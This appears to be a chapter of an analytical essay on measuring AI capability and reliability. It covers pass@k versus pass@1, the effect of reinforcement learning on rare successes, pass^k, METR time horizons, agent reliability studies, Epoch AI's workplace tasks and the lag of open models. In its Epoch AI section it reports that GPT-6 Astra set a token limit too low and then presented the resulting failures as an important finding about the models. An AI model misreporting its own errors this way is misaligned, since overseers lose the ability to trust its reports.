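The argument's third premise is that ordinary attempts also show the capability seen in the best attempt. This can be false when a record is the best of many attempts, even if the record reflects real improvement and owes little to luck.

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the success rate of the ordinary attempt. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

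pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Two models can have the same pass@1 of 10% but get very different results from repeated attempts. Suppose model A has a 10% chance on every task, while model B always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. With 10 attempts per task, A solves 65% of the tasks and B solves 10%. With 100 attempts, A solves 99.997% and B still solves 10%. Replacing B with A would raise pass@100 by 90 points, but people who ask once would get right answers no more often than before.

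Pass@1 is at least pass@k divided by k, because making k attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most k. A pass@4 of 80% therefore guarantees a pass@1 of at least 20%, but a pass@10,000 of 80% guarantees only 0.008%. The third premise is strongest when the record is a single-attempt score, as most results in the Intelligence Index are, and weakest when a developer searched through thousands of attempts.

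### Measuring pass@k

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard method. They make n attempts at a task, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. For example, if one attempt in ten is correct, then half of all possible groups of five include it, and the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 10% straight into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

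Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex models, early systems for writing code, on 164 short programming problems. One version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of them with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 99% with ten attempts. But the problems varied widely in difficulty. A related model solved three of them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt, so in 100 attempts it would almost certainly solve the first two but would have only a 39% chance of solving the third.

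A model's best settings can also depend on k. Raising the temperature setting makes a model's choices more random, so its attempts vary more. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Tuning that model for the best result out of 100 attempts would therefore have made its ordinary attempt worse.

### How far repeated attempts go

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended these curves to 10,000 attempts per problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. But none of the Pythia models they tried solved any of a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

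On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. With the same supporting software for each model, five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over many tasks, that chance often shrinks far more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to the hardest tasks. The easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and after that nearly all the remaining failures are on tasks where each attempt has a close to zero chance of success.

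They proved that the failure rate after k attempts falls like 1/k^b when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 50% with one attempt, 9% with 10 and 1% with 100. When more of the tasks are very hard, b is smaller. At b = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes ten times as many attempts.

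Real models fall between A and B. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the results of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 mathematics problems from the Large Language Monkeys data. The model solved a problem on 27% of attempts, on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would be expected to solve 96% of them within 10 attempts. The expected figure from the measured success rates is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

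| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 27% | 61% | 83% | 98% |

With 10,000 attempts at each problem, Llama solved all but two of the 128 problems at least once. Anyone who saw only that result would badly overestimate how well it does on a single attempt.

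### Finding the right attempt

A correct attempt is useful only if somebody can recognize it. In formal mathematics a proof checker does this automatically, and in programming a set of tests often can. Without such a tool, the user has to guess which attempt is right.

Guessing which attempt is correct recovers only a small part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues took the Codex-S attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, they solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when they used tests to choose. Brown and colleagues tried reward models, which are AI systems trained to score answers, and majority voting, which takes the most common answer and so never picks a correct one that turns up once in a thousand attempts. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of mathematics problems that Llama answered correctly at least once rose from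 82.9% to 98.4%. The share solved by the selection method that improved the most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Even tests can accept wrong answers, and this limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Among the programs that pass, the share that is correct is

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time and 5% of its incorrect programs pass the tests, 69% of the passing programs are correct. Extra attempts produce more passing programs, but the share that is correct stays the same. On a harder task, where the model succeeds 1% of the time, that share is 17%. A passing result is therefore least trustworthy on hard tasks, where repeated attempts should help most.

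Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect by using a benchmark's ordinary tests to choose programs, then checking those programs against a much larger hidden set. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the ordinary tests but fail the hidden ones. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In cases where a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero.

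Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

The SWE-bench Lite result has a related limitation. Its tests come from the human programmers' fixes, so they exist only because somebody has already solved the problem. A developer with a new bug would have to write the tests first, so the jump from 15.9% to 56% partly reflects access to information from a known solution.

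### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is the most striking example of a maximum reached through search. It shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unbounded speeds in a finite time, which settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents working at once reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours.

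The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, enough for 130 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes company executives putting the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits Willison's calculation that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at public rates for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

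This was not pass@10,000, however, because the attempts were far from independent. Agents within a group could talk to each other and sent 2.7 million messages. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem and passed the best insights from one group to another. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. The formula for pass@k assumes independent attempts, so it can't be used here to estimate how likely one agent would have been to succeed alone.

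The model was also new. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Quanta Magazine notes that it was not available to the public. The proof therefore came from both a better model and an enormous search. OpenAI has not published results for a single agent working on the same problem, or for 10,000 agents running GPT-6 Astra. Without those comparisons, nobody can say how much of the achievement would carry over to an ordinary attempt. The proof is good evidence of what a company with millions of dollars and a proof checker can do, but much weaker evidence of what a subscriber can get by asking one question.

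### An ideal chooser

A search can also run across different models. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. They compared the best single model on each benchmark with several hypothetical systems that always choose perfectly.

| System | Average score | Average cut in errors |
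|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | none |
| Ideal choice of model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| Perfect judge of one run from every model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Perfect judge of ten runs from every model | 95.2% | 82% |

The ideal chooser in the second row picks a model before seeing its answer, so it gets that model's average success rate on the question. The perfect judge sees all the answers and picks a correct one whenever there is one.

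Choosing the model with the best results creates the same selection bias as on leaderboards. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the luckiest would score 79% on average over ten runs. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how the apparent advantage shrinks with more runs and extrapolating to an unlimited number. They checked the result against a second statistical method and simulated data. The correction lowered the ideal chooser's average score only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but it lowered the score on one coding benchmark by 4.5 points.

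The gains look larger in the headline percentages than in the scores. Between the first two rows, the average error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. Fowler and colleagues get 54% because they calculate the cut on each benchmark and then average the results, so a rise in accuracy from 95.1% to 99.3% on an easy coding test counts as an 86% cut in errors. Measured by the average error rate, ten runs and a perfect judge cut errors by 73% rather than 82%.

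The perfect judge is also unrealistic on multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond, a science test, offers four options per question. If 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, and a perfect judge would give the system full credit. The judge's 100% on GPQA Diamond with a single run from each model is therefore almost meaningless. Most of the other benchmarks ask for working code, where a guess is much less likely to be right.

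Nobody has either of these choosers, because an ideal choice of model requires knowing each model's chance on each question in advance, and a perfect judge requires knowing the answer. The abstract presents the 82% as a comparison at matched cost, but in the detailed results, running everything costs an average of $9.34, against $0.17 for the best single model, with the judge's work counted as free. Fowler and colleagues are probably right that a less wasteful procedure could be much cheaper, since it could stop at the first correct answer, but it would still need a judge.

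Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, used a similar method on 71 open models. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and for each text kept only the lowest loss from any model. As total model size grows, their fitted loss approaches 2.21 for single models and 1.25 for this ideal combination. They say that no real system corresponds to the combination, since finding the lowest loss requires already having the text.

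These results show that models' strengths differ, so a system that chose well among them could outperform the best single model. But the results measure an upper limit, and a real system could score anywhere between the best single model and that limit. Until somebody builds such a system and tests it on new questions, we can infer little from the 82% about what users ordinarily get.

### Training that improves the first attempt

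The ordinary attempt can also improve while the best of many attempts stays the same or gets worse. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one of the main ways of training reasoning models, can have this effect. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Suppose model A were trained to be more like model B, so that it always solved four tasks in ten and never solved the other six. Its pass@1 would rise from 10% to 40%, and its pass@100 would fall from nearly 100% to 40%. People who ask once would be four times as likely to get a right answer, but people who can run 100 attempts and check the results would be less likely to get one.

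*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in real models. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

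Lucky guesses could have produced the same result, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest questions it had solved in a set of school-level problems. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps. The programming results support the same conclusion, because it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

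Training probably loses rare successes because it seldom gets the chance to reward them. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes eight attempts during training, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and there is nothing to reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems shifts the model towards whatever works there, and the rare success can disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on these rarely solved problems. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems preserved the rare successes, so the losses are at least partly avoidable.

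*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model in which different problems share a set of solution strategies. Once the strategies are specialized, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem, because making one strategy more likely makes others less likely. The theorem doesn't cover training that creates a new strategy, which the other side of the dispute says can happen.

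### New abilities or better odds?

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but does not add new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger one scored well above its original version at every number of attempts.

Other papers have found that reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model beat its starting version at every number of attempts tested. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the starting version. Even with only eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%, more than the starting version solved with 256. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version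 didn't, and missed one that the starting version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, but the trained model had few problems left to solve by then.

Some of the disagreement may come from how well the models could do each task before further training. A model trained on a huge amount of mathematics can already solve most problems on a mathematics test, if only rarely, so further training has little to add. Its training data probably included far fewer formal specifications, so further training may add more there. *AuXSpec* cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve mostly on tasks where it began weak. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change their result.

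The broadest recent comparison mostly supports the sceptics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 publicly released models against the reasoning models that they started from, on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is reaching an answer before the token limit. With tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, this made up 82% of the change.
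- Reliability is being right more often once finished. Sixteen of the models had starting versions that nearly always finished within the limit used in training, and on physics reliability rose in all sixteen.
- Reach is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same count in the other direction. It never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

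Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. Only 3.5% of these apparent new abilities held up when Yang resampled the problems or read the solutions. Much of the finishing gain was also available without training. With about 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% on one group of problems and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with about 64,000 tokens.

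The evidence as of late 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and sometimes adds new ones, mostly where the model started out weak. How often it adds new solutions in frontier models is unknown. These experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, while the leading companies train much larger ones with methods they don't fully disclose. Eight attempts are also too few to reproduce the crossovers that Yue and colleagues saw at tens or hundreds of attempts.

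Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training then raises its success rate to one in two, a researcher who made 256 attempts before training would probably record a new ability, while one who made 10,000 would record an improvement in an existing one. For someone who asks once, the improvement is the same either way. The distinction matters more to a company searching for a proof with thousands of agents, because the company is looking for rare successes, which training can remove.

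## Whether ordinary runs become dependable

One correct answer is enough for somebody who asks a single question and can check the reply. A company that wants an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a database) to handle refunds all day needs it to succeed every time. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks:

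pass^k = the average over tasks of p^k

Here p is again the chance that one attempt succeeds. More attempts raise pass@k but lower pass^k.

With three attempts per task, model A from the earlier example, which has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, solves 27% of the tasks at least once. Model B, which always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, solves 10%. But A solves only 0.1% of the tasks on all three attempts (pass^3), while B still solves 10%. A record based on the best of many attempts can therefore go to the less dependable model.

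A pass^k score also limits what pass@1 can be. AA-AnalystAgent tests spreadsheet and document analysis. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts. Its pass@1 must therefore be between 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, and 91%, if every question were equally hard for it.

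### Small errors in long tasks

A long task is like a series of attempts that must all succeed. Suppose each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e)

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, an 80% chance of completing 22 and a 99% chance of completing one. Halving the error rate doubles all three lengths, so their ratios stay the same. If each step takes a human roughly the same time, the 50% time horizon is always about 3 times the 80% horizon and 69 times the 99% horizon.

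| Success rate | 50% horizon divided by this horizon | Task length if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 69 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 693 | 83 seconds |

In this model, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time grows in proportion to the length it can complete 50% of the time, but is always much shorter. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human two days can succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a human a quarter of an hour.

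Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so e is better understood as the rate of unrepaired mistakes. The bigger problem is that the model treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, measures horizons directly. It estimates how long human experts take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages.

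The two horizons have grown at about the same rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls their trends "very similar" and expects the same at higher success rates. This supports the third premise, though reliability follows after a delay. For example, if horizons double every four months and the ratios in the table hold, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in six or seven months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in about two years.

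The evidence is less clear for the newest models. Some readers of METR's early-2026 results thought the 50% horizon had begun to rise faster than the 80% horizon, but the latest 50% figures are the least certain. METR (2026) said in January that even its enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. A divergence among the newest models could therefore come from the curve-fitting rather than the models themselves.

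METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating from the 80% horizon doesn't solve this, because a modest error at 80% becomes a very large one at 99%. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, and on such a curve a 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon would be about 43 times the 99% horizon. If it were 5 times the 80% horizon, it would be about 200 times the 99% horizon.

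In METR's tests, GPT-5's reliability varied widely among tasks of similar length. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six runs per task, which would put the share of tasks where every run succeeds (pass^6) at about 33% and the share where at least one does (pass@6) at about 67%. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, those figures would be 1.6% and 98%. A user who knew which third of the tasks GPT-5 always completed could therefore depend on it for those tasks much more than its 50% success rate suggests.

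METR's tasks are also tidy and automatically scored. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is messier and that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate progress on it. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks employees gave to AI may have changed as the models improved. Still, the slower growth is a reason not to assume that METR's growth rates apply to other tasks.

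### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

The most detailed study of dependability has a more pessimistic headline. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
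- Robustness: whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

Their overall score is the average of the first three. They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

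The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 of the original 50 because they had errors. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and afterwards asked the agents how confident they were.

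Accuracy improved much faster than reliability. On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1, according to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, which used the February preprint covering 14 models. The paper's final version corrected one metric and blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, but the overall finding held. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers post their results, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. On τ-bench, new models were slightly more reliable.

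Some dimensions improved more than others. Agents now cope well with failing tools, and recent models break fewer rules. They are also better at estimating their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they are no better at identifying which tasks they got wrong, and users need to know this to decide whether to trust an answer. Rewording a request still causes large drops in accuracy for several models on GAIA, so ordinary users, who word requests in their own ways, can get worse results than the benchmark score.

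### What the consistency score leaves out

"Reliability" in this study doesn't mean succeeding every time. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately designed their metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them. For each task, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent improves from a 10% chance on every task to a 50% chance. Its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although its pass^3 rises from 0.1% to 12.5%.

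The same effect appears in the tracker's table. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it reliably fails. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55, while the most accurate agent has 80.0% accuracy and a consistency of 0.85. Part of the apparent plateau in consistency therefore comes from agents moving from usually failing to usually succeeding.

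The table contains enough information to work out pass^2, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed. With five runs per task,

pass^2 = accuracy − (5/16) × (1 − outcome consistency)

as long as both columns average the same runs in the same way. Dividing pass^2 by accuracy then gives the chance that an agent repeats a success.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | Chance of repeating a success |
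|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 10% | 63% |
| 27.6% | 0.69 | 18% | 65% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 36% | 72% |
| 66.5% | 0.69 | 57% | 85% |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 75% | 94% |

From the least to the most accurate of these agents, accuracy rises by 63 points and pass^2 by 65, so the more accurate agents are much more dependable for someone who wants the job done correctly every time. The study's pessimistic result is that the remaining failures are still hard to predict.

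Whether those failures matter depends on the stakes. In *New Paper*, their summary of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped being a problem. They doubt that current kinds of agents will reach that level. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work.

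They also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. But if progress is measured by the proportional cut in the shortfall from a perfect score, reliability looks less stuck. The overall reliability score is 0.69 for the least accurate agent and 0.87 for the most reliable one, which cuts the shortfall by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Between the same two agents, the error rate falls by 70%, from 83% to 25%.

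The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and a single τ-bench task accounts for almost four percentage points. The researchers set randomness to its minimum wherever a model's settings allowed, which may make those agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

A newer test suggests that agents are still far from succeeding at everyday tasks consistently enough to work unsupervised. ShellBench gives agents personal errands in a simulated world of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks. Some failures were fairly consistent, with agents overlooking the need to collect a child from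 school in 79.5% of cases. Others were less predictable, with agents recommending a duplicate or incorrect bill payment in 40.3% of cases.

The software around the model also affected the results. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software environment and 38.1% in another. A user who runs the record-holding model in a less suitable environment may score far below the record.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

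Pass^k still depends on a benchmark's definition of success, which is often something a computer can check. Epoch AI instead asked whether AI could do its own employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each result by the share of items it met on a checklist of what Epoch AI expects from its staff. A task counts as ready to automate only at a score of 100%.

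Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

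The compounding formula helps explain how a model can meet most of a rubric and still fail every task. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per item, the model would complete 1.3% of such tasks, and at 82% it would complete 14%. It would need about 93% per item to complete half.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six recent models tested still fell short of the staff standard on every task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their index scores are nearly equal, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Two Claude models met the lower contractor standard at analysing a data centre.

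The gap of 17 percentage points is large. Under the ECI formula, moving from 65% to 82% takes about 4 more ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and 11 on one with WeirdML's. That is between four and ten months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, yet the two models' ECI scores are barely distinguishable. One likely reason is that these tasks reward skills that most benchmarks don't test, such as judging which findings are important. So even a real tie for the highest ECI score is little help in predicting which model will do better work in a particular office.

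Results from the Center for AI Safety support the same conclusion. The center has human judges compare AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's, and reports the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, although the two models are less than three points apart on Epoch AI's index. The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out, so success on whole projects is rising quickly from a very low base.

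Epoch AI's own result is too narrow to show whether AI work in general is improving. About a dozen tasks from one research organization can't represent ordinary office work, and the organization's taste in charts and prose affects the grades. The choice of tasks also makes a finding that "none met the standard" more likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, models could take over more of its work while still failing every task left in the test.

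## How long cheaper and open models take to catch up

The argument's fourth premise is that cheaper and weaker systems reach the record-holder's level after a limited delay. Of these systems, open models, also called open-weight models, are the best documented. Their lag is how many months after the leader they reach a given level, and their gap is the difference between their score and the leader's on a single date.

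Even if followers stay the same amount of time behind the leader, the gap in capability widens when the leader improves faster. The highest ECI score rose by roughly 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and 14 points a year afterward. At those rates, a six-month lag grows from a gap of about 3 points to about 7.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
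| 6 | 103 | 100 | 3 |
| 12 | 106 | 103 | 3 |
| 18 | 113 | 106 | 7 |
| 24 | 120 | 113 | 7 |

The follower improves throughout and matches every record six months later, as the fourth premise requires. But the gap grows from 3 points to 7 because the leader now improves more in six months. When the leader improves at a steady pace, the gap equals that pace multiplied by the lag.

Open models can take a long time to match a leading model and still score close to the best available, if the top score has barely risen in the meantime. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V2, an open Chinese model, took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. The top score had barely risen by then. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on ECI, and GPT-4o, released the same month, scored 128.

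### Estimates of the lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model's average lag was 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and its average gap was 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it estimated four months and 8 points. This is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the first interval is wide and the method changed. The earlier estimate averaged the delay over all the score levels that open models had reached since 2023. The later one measured, for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, how long ago the best open model's level had first been reached.

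The two figures from May aren't quite consistent, since at 14 points a year a four-month lag should produce a gap of less than 5 points, not 8. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so a model can count as level while scoring a few points lower. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag rises to six months, which would imply a gap of 7 points.

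Since August 2026, estimates of the lag have ranged from two to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

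The lag is longer on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag in September was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, the top open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

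Cheaper closed models sometimes catch up just as quickly. In Epoch AI's May table, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 156.3, a level the top score had passed three months earlier. But GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 148.7, still below the 150 that GPT-5 had scored seven months earlier. Each score has a 90% interval about ten points wide, so comparisons between individual models are rough.

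### Why the estimates differ

The lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, varies by test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, the smallest lag recorded there. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and found it comparable to a closed model released five months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for such tasks.

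Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern, trailing by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models, released from January to September 2025, so open models had been catching up in this field.

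The measured lag depends even more on whether a benchmark's questions are public. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open model doing the same. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, or let the test questions slip into their training data. Two other possibilities would make the figure from private tests too high. Testers with secret questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models slightly badly. Closed developers have also had some access to supposedly private tests, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which may have raised their scores early.

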